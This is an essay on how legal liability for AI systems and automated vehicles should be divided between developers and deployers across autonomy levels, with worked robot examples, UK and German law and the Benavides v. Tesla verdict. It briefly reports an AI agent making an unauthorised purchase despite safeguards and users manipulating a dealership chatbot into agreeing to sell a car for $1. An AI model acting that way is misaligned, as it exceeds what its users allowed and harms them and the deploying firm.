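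The reverse rule, with the grocer strictly liable and the developer liable for carelessness, works just as well in theory. The two rules differ in how badly they perform if courts fail to detect carelessness. In the worst case, the careless firm never pays, and the losses are those in the rows for a single payer. Making the grocer strictly liable is then better at collaborator level, where the loss is 0 rather than 1,500. Making the developer strictly liable is better at approver level (200 rather than 600) and at observer level (0 rather than 2,000). This is the economic case for moving strict liability to the developer as autonomy rises, and these figures put the move between collaborator and approver level. The case is stronger if courts find a developer's carelessness harder to judge than a grocer's. That seems likely, because an expert can count the robots on a supervisor's screen more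 easily than assess a year of testing.

Another solution is to collect more in total than the harm. Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* would have the manufacturers of self-driving cars pay damages to the state. In its model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about the same as no liability would. If the state can collect damages, the grocer and the developer could each pay for the full harm, one to the pedestrian and the other to the state. Both would then take care at every level where their care is worth its cost. But together they would pay 8,000 for an approver-level robot that causes 4,000 of harm, so they would withdraw some robots that are worth having.

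All of this assumes that the effects of the two precautions add up. They may overlap instead, since a robot with better cameras asks for consent to fewer dangerous crossings, leaving an attentive approver less to catch. Suppose both precautions together prevent 1,900 of harm at the approver level rather than 2,300. Once the developer has taken care, staff care prevents only 300 more, which is less than its cost of 500. The approver level then looks like the observer level, and nothing is lost if the developer alone pays. Drafters should therefore ask how much more harm each precaution prevents when the other firm's is already in place. An operator with many robots can find out by randomly varying the number of robots per supervisor between shifts and comparing near misses, first on the old software and then on the new.

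*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on AI accidents comparable in scale to nuclear ones, supports shifting more liability to developers as autonomy rises. It reports that operators become less able to reduce harm as a model gains autonomy, and also as the developer comes to know more about the model than they do. Developers should bear more of the liability in both cases. The second case matters for drafters because it can arise at a low autonomy level. For example, a grocer that steers every robot by hand still can't tell whether the brakes fail in the cold.

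### Whether contracts make the division pointless

The developer and the grocer can use their contract to move the cost of accidents between them. The economist Ronald Coase made the classic version of this argument in 1960. If the parties can bargain easily, they will reach the efficient arrangement whoever the law makes liable. Suppose the law puts all harm from an observer-level robot on the grocer. If the developer doesn't install the better cameras, the grocer expects to pay victims 3,000 more, so it offers to add 1,500 a year to the lease in return for them. The developer spends 1,000 and keeps 500, and the grocer is 1,500 better off. The robot gets the same cameras as it would if the developer were liable, and the legal rule changes only the price of the lease.

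This is a serious objection, and between large firms with good lawyers it may be mostly right. Its weakest point is that the pedestrian is not a party to the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts allocate losses between deployer and provider but don't reach the person harmed. The two firms can only divide the liability they have under the law, so when victims go mostly uncompensated, the firms will agree to take too little care. Suppose victims recover 20% of their losses under a fault rule. Skipping developer care at observer level then adds 3,000 to victims' losses but only 600 to the firms' joint liability, so the firms won't contract for that care, which costs 1,000. Nor will they contract for staff care at collaborator level, which costs 500 and saves them 400.

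The parties to a contract may also lack the information they need. A grocer that pays for extra testing in crowds has no easy way to check that the developer did it. An indemnity, in which the developer promises to refund whatever the grocer pays to victims, solves this problem by giving the developer its own reason to test. But a blanket indemnity gives the grocer no reason to spend money on staff, even at approver level, where that spending is worthwhile. The parties would have to make the refund conditional on careful supervision, and agree on what counts as careful and who keeps the records. They would then have negotiated the same combination of strict liability and fault that a statute could have given them. For a grocer with twelve robots, the whole gain from care at approver level is 9,600 a year (12 × 800), and a negotiated contract could easily cost that much. Small customers usually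 sign the developer's standard terms, which may push the loss onto them.

The grocer may also misjudge the risk. If it believes the better cameras prevent 800 of harm rather than 3,000, it won't offer 1,000 for them. The developer knows the real figure but has little reason to advertise how dangerous its robot is without them. And if a serious accident would bankrupt the firm that ends up with the liability, that firm will discount the part it couldn't pay.

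The statutory division of liability matters least when both firms are large, solvent and well informed, and victims recover their full losses. A legislature with limited time would do better to make sure that victims can recover than to fine-tune the shares between two such firms. The division matters most for small deployers and mass-market products, because their contracts will probably leave it unchanged or make it worse.

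### Supervisors who cannot supervise

The 700 of harm that staff care prevents at approver level depends on staff looking at the crossings they approve. Experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Reliable robots make the task harder because their supervisors rarely have a reason to look. If one consent request in 200 is dangerous, someone who approves every request without looking is right 99.5% of the time. If the 700 is based on staff catching 90% of dangerous requests, but in practice they catch 30%, staff care prevents only about 233 of harm, less than half of its cost.

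When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge showing how much water was left, so the operators inferred the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the core. Press coverage in the following weeks blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but argues that the designers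 who left out the gauge, and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, had at least as much influence on the outcome and got much less attention.

Surveys suggest that ordinary people judge drivers in the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that researchers from the institute, MIT and the University of Exeter asked almost 5,000 people about crashes in semi-automated cars in which both the human and the machine made mistakes. Respondents blamed the human more than the machine. If jurors think the same way, letting them divide liability by intuition at the middle levels will put too much of it on supervisors and give developers too little reason to take care.

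In civil cases the employer usually pays for a careless employee, so the grocer, rather than the person at the screen, would pay when an accident is blamed on poor supervision. The grocer did choose how many robots each person watches, but the developer decided what the screen shows, how long a request stays open and how often it appears. A developer should therefore be able to blame careless supervision only if an ordinary person could have supervised well with that screen and that workload.

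*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a statute to settle such questions for cars. It sorts driving into four modes. A person drives in conventional mode, and the computer drives in autonomous mode. In supervisory mode, the computer drives and a person is responsible for watching it. The fourth mode is for testing. The rules specify when responsibility passes from the computer to the person and when the person's conduct counts as negligent. Widen and Koopman make the rules this specific because a vague rule on shared driving would let a manufacturer point to the complicated interaction between person and machine in every case, and deserving victims would get nothing.

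For the machine's side of the division, Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes that a court treat the software as a legal "Computer Driver" and ask whether it drove as well as an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. If it didn't, it was negligent. The victim has to show only what the car did, not find the flaw in the code. For a delivery robot, the test might be whether a careful person pushing a heavy trolley would have entered the crossing. This approach would raise the share of losses that victims recover without going as far as strict liability. It is less helpful for an accident that no human would have caused or could have avoided, and it doesn't cover tasks that people don't do.

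Some scholars would assess each interaction instead of using levels. *Acting with AI* (2026) bases liability on how the person and the AI shared the planning that led to the harm. For example, the developer is liable if the person handed over the planning as they would to an independent contractor. This approach works best when courts can reconstruct who planned what; otherwise, strict liability serves victims better. In the approver setting, it is probably too detailed to use for every broken wrist, but it could help decide whether staff were careless in a serious case.

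### The United Kingdom: the driver, the authorised entity and the insurer

UK law largely does not recognise the middle levels of autonomy for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The law treats a car that needs this monitoring as an ordinary car with an ordinary driver, however advanced its technology.

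The government may authorise a vehicle that passes. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a firm with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. The authorisation lists the places and circumstances in which each self-driving feature may operate. If a vehicle has several features, it must also be possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment, so the Act in effect grades autonomy separately for each session of use.

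Some features need a person in the car who can take over, whom the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the "user-in-charge". While the feature is driving, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This immunity from criminal charges does not cover unpaid tolls, bad parking by a user who then walks away, or use of the feature outside its authorised conditions by someone who has tampered with the vehicle. The user must also prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the person must be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat. They need not watch the road, and can use the car's built-in screen but not a phone.

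The car hands over driving with a "transition demand", a signal that the person must take control by the end of a set period. The car has to keep driving safely during that period, and the person's immunity ends when the period does. Under the Act, the person still keeps the immunity if they fail to respond and the car doesn't deal safely with that, or if the car returns control in a position from which even a careful driver could not have avoided the offence. The Act doesn't fix the length of the period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

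Drafters of rules for other systems could copy this approach, which turns the question of whether a person had time to act into a number that engineers can test. If the number for the delivery robot were ten seconds, any accident that developed faster than that would be attributed to the machine. Most pavement accidents probably take less than ten seconds to develop, so an approver's or observer's responsibility would be quite narrow.

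Victims rely on a different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which came into force in 2021, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, who can include the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer under product liability law. Compensation may be lower if the victim contributed to the accident, for example if the injured owner had not installed a software update.

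When the insurer pays first, the pedestrian doesn't have to wait while two firms argue about a log. But the developer's incentive to take care then depends on how much the insurer recovers from it. With the robot's figures, the developer takes care at observer level if it expects to refund at least a third of the harm (1,000/3,000), and at approver level only if it expects to refund at least 62.5%. Insurers need data to recover that much. The government is considering requiring firms to keep, for 39 months, records of when the system was driving, which covers the three years an injured person has to sue and three more months to process the claim.

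For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This operator is the Act's closest equivalent to the robot's control room. The department accepts that remote staff may advise a vehicle, for example by identifying an object or suggesting a path, but thinks these tasks should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. An approver whose consent is the last safeguard at a busy junction would have a safety-critical task, which goes beyond this advisory role.

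Much of this is not yet operating. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of the part on permits for automated taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026, and that from 7 January 2027 firms may not market a car as "self-driving" unless it legally has that status. Much of the rest still needed detailed regulations in July 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, is expected in the second half of 2027. Until vehicles are authorised, the immunity applies to nobody, and there is no evidence of how the division works in a real accident.

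### Germany: the keeper pays at every level

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for injuries and damage caused by the vehicle's operation, regardless of fault. The keeper can avoid liability only by showing force majeure. This holds at every level of automation. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

Amendments in 2017 allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while an automated function is in control. Anyone who switches the function on still counts as the driver, and must stay alert enough to take over when the system asks or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer cope. The amendments also doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for death and injury, from €5 million to €10 million, when an automated function causes the accident. A 2021 amendment allowed vehicles with no driver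 in approved areas, as long as a human "technical supervisor" can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle from outside. The supervisor's role resembles the robot's approver and observer settings.

The German law therefore changes what the human has to do as autonomy rises but leaves the same party paying the victim. If the same rule applied to delivery robots, the grocer would pay whether or not the robot was steering itself, and would have to pursue the developer under product liability. The advantage is that nobody needs to establish the autonomy level before compensating the pedestrian. The rule is weakest at observer level, where the developer's care matters most but its incentive to take care depends on whether the grocer or its insurer can prove a defect. Records matter as much here as in Britain, and insurers told the UK's Department for Transport that German law already requires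 automated vehicles to store location data.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

American states mostly leave the division of liability to juries. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system at SAE Level 2, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

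In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than" supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer. Business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to erase the judgment or at least cut the punitive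 award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share.

The case is a partial exception to Elish's pattern because the driver, McGee, did not take all the blame. But McGee was plainly careless and still got most of it, and a one-third share would be too small to change a developer's behavior in the robot example. If a jury assigns the developer a third of the harm whether or not it has taken care, then at observer level, where care prevents 3,000 of harm, taking care saves the developer 1,000, exactly what it costs. At approver level it saves about 533, which is less than the cost.

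Tesla's $42.6 million is 33% of the total losses of about $129 million. Tesla was the only defendant at the trial, and with punitive damages it owes almost twice those losses. Under the approver-level figures, payments must also exceed the harm for fixed shares to make both firms take care, but no one chose the size of Tesla's award for that purpose. Juries rarely award punitive damages, which are meant to punish bad conduct, and judges often reduce them, so a developer can't plan its testing budget around them.

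Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault when automated decisions lead to unlawful discrimination, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors. If courts judge fault accurately, this works at every level of autonomy, because a careful firm pays nothing and a careless one pays a lot. It works less well if fact-finders adjust the shares to reach the result they want. The study cites work by Best and Donohue on states where victims recover nothing once their share of the fault passes 50%. Juries there were less likely to put a victim above 50% than juries in states without that bar. Jurors who know that a few percentage points decide whether a victim gets any money may adjust the shares accordingly, and a statute that makes a developer's liability depend on a percentage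 would invite the same adjustment.

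## Choose steps, a slope or a single rule between levels

A legislature that doesn't want juries to divide liability case by case can fix in advance how liability changes with autonomy. It can make liability jump at one boundary (a step), raise it a little at each level (a slope), or keep it the same at every level (a single rule). Firms will respond to this choice because a robot's autonomy setting affects how much they expect to pay in damages. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one firm both builds and runs the delivery robots, so the division between developer and grocer doesn't matter yet.

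### What a step does

If the fault rule covers the approver setting and strict liability covers the observer setting, the firm pays victims 800 a year per robot with approvers and 3,500 with observers. Switching to observers would add 2,700 to these payments and save 2,000 in running costs. The firm would lose 700, so it keeps its robots at approver level, even though switching would make everyone together 2,500 better off. In a fleet of 500 robots, staying at approver level costs an extra 250,000 a year in injuries and damage and an extra 1 million in running costs.

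The extra sensor from the earlier example doesn't make moving up worthwhile for the firm. It costs 300 a year and cuts observer-level harm to 3,000, but moving up with the sensor still costs the firm 2,500 more (2,200 in damages and 300 for the sensor) and saves only 2,000. Legislators may have wanted the step to make observer-level robots safer, but the firm neither deploys robots at that level nor buys the sensor.

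A slope raises liability at the approver level too. If victims there recovered 60% of their losses, the firm would pay 2,400 in liability at that level and 3,500 at the observer level. Moving up would add 1,100 in liability but save 2,000, so the firm would move. It would also move under strict liability at both levels, because moving would cut its payments by 500.

| Rule | Payments, approver | Payments, observer | Change in payments | Firm's gain from moving up |
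|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault at both levels | 800 | 700 | −100 | 2,100 |
| Step: fault, then strict | 800 | 3,500 | +2,700 | −700 |
| Slope: 60%, then strict | 2,400 | 3,500 | +1,100 | 900 |
| Strict at both levels | 4,000 | 3,500 | −500 | 2,500 |

Only strict liability at both levels makes the firm's gain from moving up equal to society's. The fault rule at both levels also leads the firm to move up here, but it would do so even if observer-level robots caused 7,000 of harm and the move left society 1,000 worse off. The firm would still gain 1,400 because it would pay only 600 more in damages.

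### When firms crowd below a boundary

Bunching happens when firms crowd just on the cheaper side of a boundary. To see when a liability rule causes it, call the part of the expected harm that the firm doesn't pay for "unpaid harm". Under the fault rule at approver level, unpaid harm is 3,200. Then, for any two neighbouring levels:

firm's gain from moving up = total gain − (unpaid harm before the move − unpaid harm after it)

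The firm moves up a level only if the total gain exceeds the difference in brackets. If the total gain is positive but smaller, the firm stays at the lower level even though moving would be better overall. Under the step, the difference is 3,200 and the total gain is 2,500, so the firm stays. With 60% recovery at approver level, the difference is 1,600, so the firm moves.

If the higher level has full strict liability, no harm there goes unpaid, and the hurdle equals the unpaid harm at the lower level. The danger of the observer setting doesn't affect the hurdle, so a robot that becomes much safer without an approver faces the same hurdle of 3,200 as one that becomes much more dangerous. Legislators may like a hurdle that slows the spread of autonomous systems, but this one slows safe systems as much as risky ones.

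Making firms pay for more of the harm at the lower level reduces the liability that moving up adds. In this example, the firm moves up once recovery at approver level exceeds 37.5%, because it then pays more than 1,500 there and moving up adds less than 2,000. Firms that save less from the move will move up only when recovery at the lower level is higher.

Paying victims more doesn't remove the hurdle if the money comes from someone other than the firm. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, the policy analyst Haykel (2025) describes options for harm by AI agents, including a no-fault fund, which pays victims quickly without asking who was to blame. Such a fund could cover the pedestrian's losses at approver level, but the hurdle would remain unless the firm's contributions rose with the harm its robots cause.

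### Whether smaller steps only move the problem down

The robot has five settings, so a drafter could raise recovery from 20% at operator level to 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% at observer level. Suppose, for simplicity, that expected harm is 4,000 at every level. Each move up then has a hurdle of 800. The four hurdles add up to 3,200, the same as the single step, so smaller steps spread the hurdle over more boundaries without reducing the total.

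If each move up is worth 1,000 to everyone together, smaller steps work well because the firm clears each hurdle of 800 and reaches observer level. With a single step below observer level, it would have stopped at approver level and lost the last 1,000.

If each move up a level is worth only 500, smaller steps do worse than a single step. Even the first small step deters the firm, so the robot stays at operator level and everyone together misses out on 2,000. With the single step, the firm would have moved freely up to approver level, and the loss would have been only 500.

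Smaller steps look better when gains vary a lot between firms. Suppose the gains at every boundary are spread evenly between zero and some amount above 3,200, and firms decide on each move separately. A hurdle of 800 then stops a quarter as many firms as a hurdle of 3,200, and the firms it stops lose a quarter as much on average. The loss at each boundary is one-sixteenth as large, so the total across four boundaries is a quarter of the loss from the single step. Drafters who know little about individual firms should therefore probably prefer smaller steps, unless they have reason to think each extra degree of autonomy brings only a small gain.

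### Evidence from cars and from French firms

Nobody seems to have measured bunching at a liability boundary on an autonomy scale, but economists have measured it at other legal thresholds. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese fuel-economy rules whose targets loosened in steps as a car's weight rose. A carmaker could therefore get an easier target by adding just enough weight to reach the next step.

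Ito and Sallee compared the number of cars at the weights where the target dropped with the number they would expect if there were no steps and the distribution were smooth. From the excess, they estimated that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the rules were meant to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to other people. A rough calculation based on deaths put the loss at about $1 billion a year.

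Their theory also covers smooth slopes. A target that loosens steadily as cars get heavier still gives carmakers an incentive to add weight, in proportion to the slope's steepness. The distortion is larger when the characteristic is easier to change. Changing a car's weight requires a redesign, but a night manager can change a robot's autonomy setting with one tap. This suggests that firms could respond more strongly to a liability boundary than carmakers do to a weight-based target, although giving up a level of autonomy may also cost a firm more than adding some weight to a car.

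In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based fuel targets did better than a flat target for every car, because a flat target is more expensive for heavy cars to meet. The weight that carmakers added in response offset part of this benefit. A flat target did better still if carmakers could trade compliance with one another. This argument for grading is weaker for liability. A fuel target requires a certain result from every car, but strict liability works like a price on harm. Each firm takes only the precautions that cost it less than the harm they prevent, so no firm needs an easier target. The stronger reason for grading liability is that different parties are able to prevent accidents as AI systems become more autonomous.

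French firms that reach 50 employees have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report details of their staff to the Labor Ministry. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The United States has no such bulge. French firms were also scarcer than expected at larger sizes.

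Garicano and colleagues then built a model in which better managers run larger firms. A manager stays at 49 employees if that is more profitable than growing to the preferred size and paying the regulatory cost. The robot firm makes the same comparison. They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals depend heavily on how French wages adjust, so they don't carry over to robots. The bulge is more useful evidence because it shows directly that firms give up growth to stay below a line.

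When wages can fall freely in the model, smaller firms' profits rise by about 7%, because they pay lower wages and avoid the regulatory cost. Firms below a liability boundary may gain in a similar way when the rule holds back rivals with more autonomous AI systems, which would give the firms below it a reason to lobby to keep the rule.

Garicano and colleagues also discuss a study of Portugal, where labour laws have several size thresholds. Firms there don't cluster clearly at any one size, but the study still found substantial effects on productivity. Legislators who replace one large step with several small ones may therefore stop seeing a cluster even though the steps still affect productivity.

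Firms don't always bunch below a threshold. Ito and Sallee cite research that found American livestock farms shrank to stay under a size threshold, but also research that found no sign of firms adjusting their size to escape the Clean Air Act. Bunching probably depends on whether the savings from staying below the line exceed the cost of doing so, as in the formula above.

### One strict rule at every level

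If steps and slopes both distort the choice of level, a legislature could ignore autonomy altogether. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a draft law for legislators to adopt, written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their most powerful models, and would bar them from arguing in their defense that the AI "acted on its own" or behaved unexpectedly.

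The institute argues that developing the most powerful AI is like blasting or handling toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's lab. Developers, it adds, use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. The bill would therefore void contracts that force others to reimburse a frontier developer. If several frontier developers were involved, each would be liable to the victims for the whole loss, and they would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

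Representative Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which also leans toward strict liability, is closer to a general rule. It concerns harm caused by developers' agents, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking, by contrast, would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, Stanciuc reports.

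Under a single strict rule, the firm's gain from more autonomy equals everyone's gain, as the table shows. As under Germany's rule for vehicle keepers, courts can compensate the victim without working out the system's autonomy level, and firms have no reason to understate it.

Strict liability also covers harm that careful firms fail to prevent. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unapproved purchases. Haykel takes this as a sign that agents can cause harm even when nobody was grossly careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether the fault rule is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties.

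Even a single rule has cutoffs. The model bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. It applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers are more likely to cluster just below the training threshold than the harm thresholds, because they know how much computation they are using and can stop just short, but they can't control harm that precisely. However, the bill counts harm per event or over any 12 months, so the hundredth death in a year could make a developer strictly liable for all hundred. Both sides would then fight hard over whether the model caused that last death. The CLAIM Act would need a different kind of cutoff, because courts would have to decide which systems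 count as agents.

The grocer's robot would almost never fall under the model bill, because it is a narrow system and its accidents are small. For ordinary accidents, the Future of Life Institute has a companion bill on product liability, which requires the victim to show that the model was defective. Distributors and deployers could also be liable under it, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

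### What a single rule gets wrong

If a tool causes 10 of harm a year, strict liability adds 10 a year to its developer's expected payments, so the objection that strict liability at every level burdens simple tools is weaker than it sounds. If strict liability makes an approver-level robot unprofitable by adding 3,200 to its costs, the robot was profitable only because victims were bearing that 3,200. The burden is a problem when insurance and legal fees are large compared with the harm, as they may be for a small developer with one cheap product. It is also a problem when the tool's benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it, since the developer then bears the full cost of the harm without being paid for all of the good.

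The more serious objection is that users can prevent some harm, especially at low autonomy levels. At collaborator level, where the grocer's staff share the driving, the loss in the earlier table is 1,500 per robot if the developer alone pays. The staff would have no financial reason to stay alert. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the developer and the end user both shape a model's behavior.

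Two cases from Haykel's report show how much deployers can matter. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealership put a barely customised version of ChatGPT on its website, and users got it to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealership could have limited the bot to questions about cars far more easily than OpenAI could have anticipated this use. In the second case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The model bill also rules out "the AI did it" as a defence, but the tribunal made the deployer pay.

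Pearson (2026) argues for reducing end users' liability further by shielding them from negligence claims, because AI models are complex, unpredictable and quick to change. This argument is reasonable for someone who asks a research agent for a report and has no way to check what it does, but much less convincing for a grocer who decides how many robots each supervisor watches.

The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that deployers could get a claim dismissed if the developer was available and solvent. A supervisor who approves every crossing without looking has neither modified nor intentionally misused the robot, so the Act would give the grocer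 little reason to train supervisors better.

A single rule can take users into account without a separate rule for each level. Under the earlier combination of strict liability for the developer and fault for the grocer, a court would consider autonomy only when deciding what a careful user should have done. A collaborator who steers into a pedestrian has been careless, but an observer who had no time to press stop has not. The combination is still weakest at the lowest levels, where a court does the most damage if it misses the user's carelessness.

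### Tools for building a slope

Some legislatures will still want the fault rule at low levels and strict liability at high ones, perhaps because they can't pass a strict rule for everything. They then need a way to raise what firms pay at the levels in between. The method they choose affects who gets the money and which precautions firms take, even when the average payment is the same.

**A presumption of fault** shifts the burden of proof from the victim to the firm, which must show that it was careful. If carelessness causes half of the harm at approver level, a presumption could raise recovery from 20% to at most about 50%, unless some careful firms fail to prove their care. The real figure would be lower because some victims still won't sue. The main advantage of a presumption is that it gives the firm, which holds the logs, a reason to keep and produce them. Legislators can also vary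 its strength by level, for example by letting courts infer fault at consultant level and requiring them to presume it at approver level.

The AI LEAD Act contains a mild presumption of this kind for product defects. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer that a design defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. The drawback of all such presumptions is that drafters can't choose the recovery rate directly and learn what it is only after several years of claims.

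**Liability shares** let drafters directly set how much of the harm a firm pays for. A statute could make the firm pay for 60% of all harm at approver level, whether or not it was careless. But the victim would then bear the other 40% unless somebody else paid it. A 60% share is also just below the 62.5% needed to make the developer's extra care at that level worth its cost.

Shares work better when they divide the whole loss between the developer and the grocer. Suppose they pay 60% and 40% at approver level, and the developer pays everything at observer level. Moving up then costs the developer 1,100 more in damages and saves the grocer 1,600 in damages and 2,000 in running costs. Raising the lease by between 1,100 and 3,600 a year leaves both better off, so they should be able to agree on an increase. As long as victims recover their full losses at both levels, the two firms together face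 no hurdle to moving up. If they can't renegotiate the lease, though, the developer may refuse to offer the observer setting. Fixed shares can also leave both firms with too little reason to take care at the middle levels, as the equal split did.

**Caps** limit what a firm pays per accident. Germany has a simple graded cap, which is higher for accidents caused by automated driving functions. Suppose that of the 4,000 in approver-level harm, 3,000 comes from minor accidents and 1,000 from a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 1 million. Strict liability with a cap of 400,000 then costs the firm 3,400 a year, which leaves a hurdle of only 600. The cap makes the firm's costs more predictable, but the victim of the worst accident recovers only 40%. The cap also discourages precautions against the worst accidents. A device that costs 500 a year and prevents the worst accident would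 avoid 1,000 a year in expected harm, but the firm won't buy it because it would save only 400.

**Multipliers** increase the damages that successful victims receive. If courts tripled fault awards at approver level, the firm would pay 2,400 on average, the same as with a 60% share. The few victims who win would get three times their losses, while the others would still get nothing. Larger awards also attract more lawsuits. If recovery before tripling rose from 20% to 35%, the firm would pay 4,200, which is more than the harm. Drafters would have to adjust the multiplier whenever victims began to win more often.

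| Tool at approver level | Firm pays | Extra payment for moving to observer level under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fault rule | 800 | 2,700 |
| Presumption of fault, 50% recovery | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Fixed share of 60% | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| Fault awards tripled, same number of claims | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| Strict liability with a cap of 400,000 | 3,400 | 100 |

The presumption is probably the best of these for the middle levels, because only it both leaves a careful firm free of liability and improves the evidence. It also combines easily with full recovery at the top level. A multiplier is the hardest to get right.

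Safe harbours can undo any of these tools. MultiState reports that some US states offer them to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Suppose a safe harbour for approver-level robots cuts recovery there from 20% to 10%, while observer-level robots remain under strict liability. The firm then pays 400 at approver level, and moving up to observer level costs it 3,100 more instead of 2,700 more. A state that offers a safe harbour should check how it changes the gap between levels as well as whether it makes firms more careful.

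Any slope depends on an estimate of how much victims recover now. The 20% in this example is invented, and legislators would have to find the real figure for each kind of system. They could compare accidents sampled from operators' logs with the claims victims brought and the amounts they received. They would have to repeat the comparison after a few years, because the recovery rate under the fault rule will change as lawyers learn which claims succeed.

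## Stop firms from relabelling systems to stay below a boundary

A firm can stay below a liability boundary by actually keeping autonomy low or by relabelling its system. If it keeps autonomy low, its staff look at every listed crossing before the robot enters it. This can waste the gains from autonomy, as the single step did in the earlier example, but a person is still there to prevent accidents. If the firm relabels, its robots run as they would at observer level while its records still describe staff as approvers. Pedestrians then face unsupervised robots but have only the weaker legal claim that legislators intended for supervised ones.

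One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the robots would behave differently without the firm's approvers. If the robots would still enter the same crossings at the same times, the approvers have no real control over them.

### Carmakers step back from Level 3

According to S&P Global (2026), a driver may look away from the road at SAE Level 3, and the manufacturer is liable from that level up. Several carmakers have retreated from Level 3. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, and in 2026 BMW and Mercedes-Benz left their Level 3 systems out of the revised 7 Series and S-Class. Both German firms now offer advanced Level 2 systems, which require the driver to keep watching the road.

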